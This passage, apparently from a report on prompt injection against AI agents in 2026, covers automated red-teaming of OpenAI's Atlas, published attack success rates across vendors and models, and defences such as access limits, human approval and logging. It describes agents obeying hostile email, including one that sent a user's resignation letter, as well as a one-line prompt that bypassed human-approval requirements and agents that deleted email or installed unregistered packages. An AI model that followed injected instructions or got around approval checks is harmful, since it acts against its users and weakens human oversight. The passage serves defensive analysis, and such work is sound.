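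The statement accompanied a security update. OpenAI had trained an LLM to attack the Atlas agent by rewarding successful attacks. The attacking model could test an attack in a simulator, read a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before finalizing it. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find attacks before criminals did.

In one example, the attacking model put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users, but didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update. The example therefore shows that the search found a serious attack, but not how many remained.

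OpenAI's comparison with scams is fair in that attackers and defenders both keep adapting, but it may make the problem sound too familiar. A scam that fools one person may fail on the next. But because millions of people can use the same model, an attack that works on one user's agent has a good chance of working on another's if the two have similar tools and settings.

Anthropic has been similarly cautious about its own results. In a browser test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

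Google has announced automated systems that detect and respond to threats in real time, according to PYMNTS, but it has published less about how often attacks on its models succeed. In a 2026 comparison of vendors' safety documents, VentureBeat found no published prompt injection test for the Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connected services. Anthropic had published results for four kinds of task, some broken down by number of attempts. Without comparable figures, outsiders can't tell whether a vendor that publishes little has a safer or more dangerous product.

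### Why a high blocking rate can still fail

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a defense that stops each attempt with 99% probability, this gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Lowering that chance to 1% would require stopping each attempt with about 99.99% probability.

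Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate was close to that after ten attempts, at 33.6%, but much lower after 100, at 63%.

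One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, gives an extreme example. In a test of the model operating a computer's graphical interface, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes came from the same scenario, whereas if they had been spread at random, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one.

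The 0.54% average comes entirely from one of the 14 scenarios. In the other 13, 200 attempts achieved nothing. About 7.5% of attempts worked in the remaining scenario, so an attacker making ten independent attempts there would have better than even odds of at least one success. The average would therefore understate the risk to a company that used its agent in a similar way.

An attacker can also learn from each failed attempt to improve the next, so a test that replays a fixed list of attacks may make a defense look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapted to a defense could get past defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

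An attacker can also try many people once instead of one person many times. If 100,000 assistants read the same hostile email and the success rate is 1%, the attack will succeed about 1,000 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, most such emails will do very little and a few will work on many people, which may be worse for the vendor than a similar number of successes from each email.

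### How much newer models have improved

In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, VentureBeat reported. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model had withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, so a good result on one kind of task was a poor guide to results on another.

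Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, 2026. It did much better than the previous model, Opus 4.8, on every kind of task in the table below. The figures are for models with extended reasoning switched on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Task (attempts per scenario) | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with added safeguards |
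|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200) | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface (200) | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser (10) | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The Decoder responded to the browser result with an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted a more restrained remark by Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

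The perfect score depended on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's browser products offer an "auto mode", which checks incoming material for hostile instructions and separately checks the model's actions before it takes them. An attack has to get past both checks. Opus 5 alone still failed in 11 scenarios, so the perfect score is evidence that the whole product works well, but not that the model has learned to tell instructions from data. A perfect test score also doesn't rule out failures in actual use. With 129 scenarios, it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

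The coding result has a different weakness. Anthropic tuned its automated attacker on earlier models and then used it on Opus 5, so an attacker tuned on Opus 5 might do better. In the graphical interface test, the attacker could practice directly on the test scenarios. Anthropic argues that this is harsher than real life, because criminals usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. That is reasonable, but a criminal can often buy access to the same product and practice on their own account before attacking a victim.

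An outside benchmark allows a rough comparison with other vendors. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers, using 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. The attacks are meant to make agents do things that are hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

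Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the result. But it tested its own models without added safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. The differences are also large. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is more often than attackers succeeded on Opus 5 when given 15 attempts.

These figures are a few months old. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the same benchmark. Anthropic upgraded both models again on November 9, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

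Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make a model more resistant to prompt injection, so a company can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make attacks harder. Without added safeguards, attacks in the browser test succeeded 29.7% of the time against the more capable Mythos 5 but only 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Developers can make attacks succeed less often, and they can limit an agent's access so that a successful attack does less damage. David C puts more weight on the limits because ordinary software can enforce them without relying on the model's judgment. One rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an LLM reading someone's text should have no more access than that person. Under this rule, an agent would lose access to private files while reading email from strangers.

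The rule would stop many attacks, but it would also stop much of what people want from an assistant. For example, someone may want an agent to read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue a refund. A strict version of the rule would prevent the agent from issuing the refund after reading the complaint, even if the customer was honest. The developer could have a person approve the payment, or let the agent make only small refunds.

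More elaborate designs try to keep more of the convenience. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, as one of the first major publications on preventing harm through a system's design. PYMNTS mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system based on information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and uses that to decide what an agent may do with it. Such a system can block a forbidden action every time if its rules and labels are right. It can't prevent misleading summaries like the one Urlichs described, because writing a summary is a permitted action.

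OpenAI gives Atlas users simpler advice, which is to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, give it specific tasks and read its confirmation requests carefully. A request to approve the resignation letter, for example, would give the user a chance to stop it. OpenAI also warns against broad orders, such as telling an agent to review all email and do whatever is necessary. That warning is sensible for the same reason, but following it means giving up some of the freedom that makes an agent attractive.

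Human approval works best when software outside the model enforces it, as in IronCurtain. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* describes coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic that companies had connected to GitHub, a service where programmers share and review code. In some cases, outsiders could put hostile instructions in the notes on a proposed change. Some of the tools required a person's approval for major tasks, but researchers found that a one-line prompt could bypass that requirement.

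David C also advises companies to record what their agents read and do, including failed tool commands. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right, so a burst of failed commands may be the first sign of one. Monitoring is less useful against someone who perfected the attack elsewhere and needs only one attempt.

### Failures that were not prompt injection

Some of the agent failures that drew attention in 2026 had causes other than prompt injection. Hostile text did not cause the deletion of Summer Yue's email or the installation of unregistered packages, and the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. The GitHub attacks were prompt injection, because agents treated text from outsiders as instructions.

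The distinction affects which defenses would help. A model that ignored every hostile instruction could still have deleted Yue's email or installed the wrong package. Access limits, such as a list of approved packages, can guard against these failures and also reduce the damage from a successful injection. They are therefore worth having even if models become much harder to attack.

### One class of flaw or many bugs?

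The evidence supports treating prompt injection as a class of flaw with a common cause. It affects different vendors' models in email, browsers and coding tools, and many attacks work on more than one model. Fixes to individual products often block only one route of attack, and AgentFlayer's researchers got around OpenAI's check on image addresses. Vendors still have to fix such bugs, but the next product may open new routes by connecting the same kind of model to new tools.

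Opus 5's results complicate this view but don't refute it. Attack rates fell across coding, graphical interfaces and web browsing, so vendors can reduce the whole class of attacks as well as patch individual cases. But the model still has no boundary that always stops hostile text, and a developer can't tell in advance which situation will be the one in 14.

David C, OpenAI and Willison have all described prompt injection as a lasting problem. There is no good evidence that Newman has said so in her own voice. Provos, whom she covered, has acknowledged that IronCurtain can't stop prompt injection, for example, but that doesn't establish her own view.
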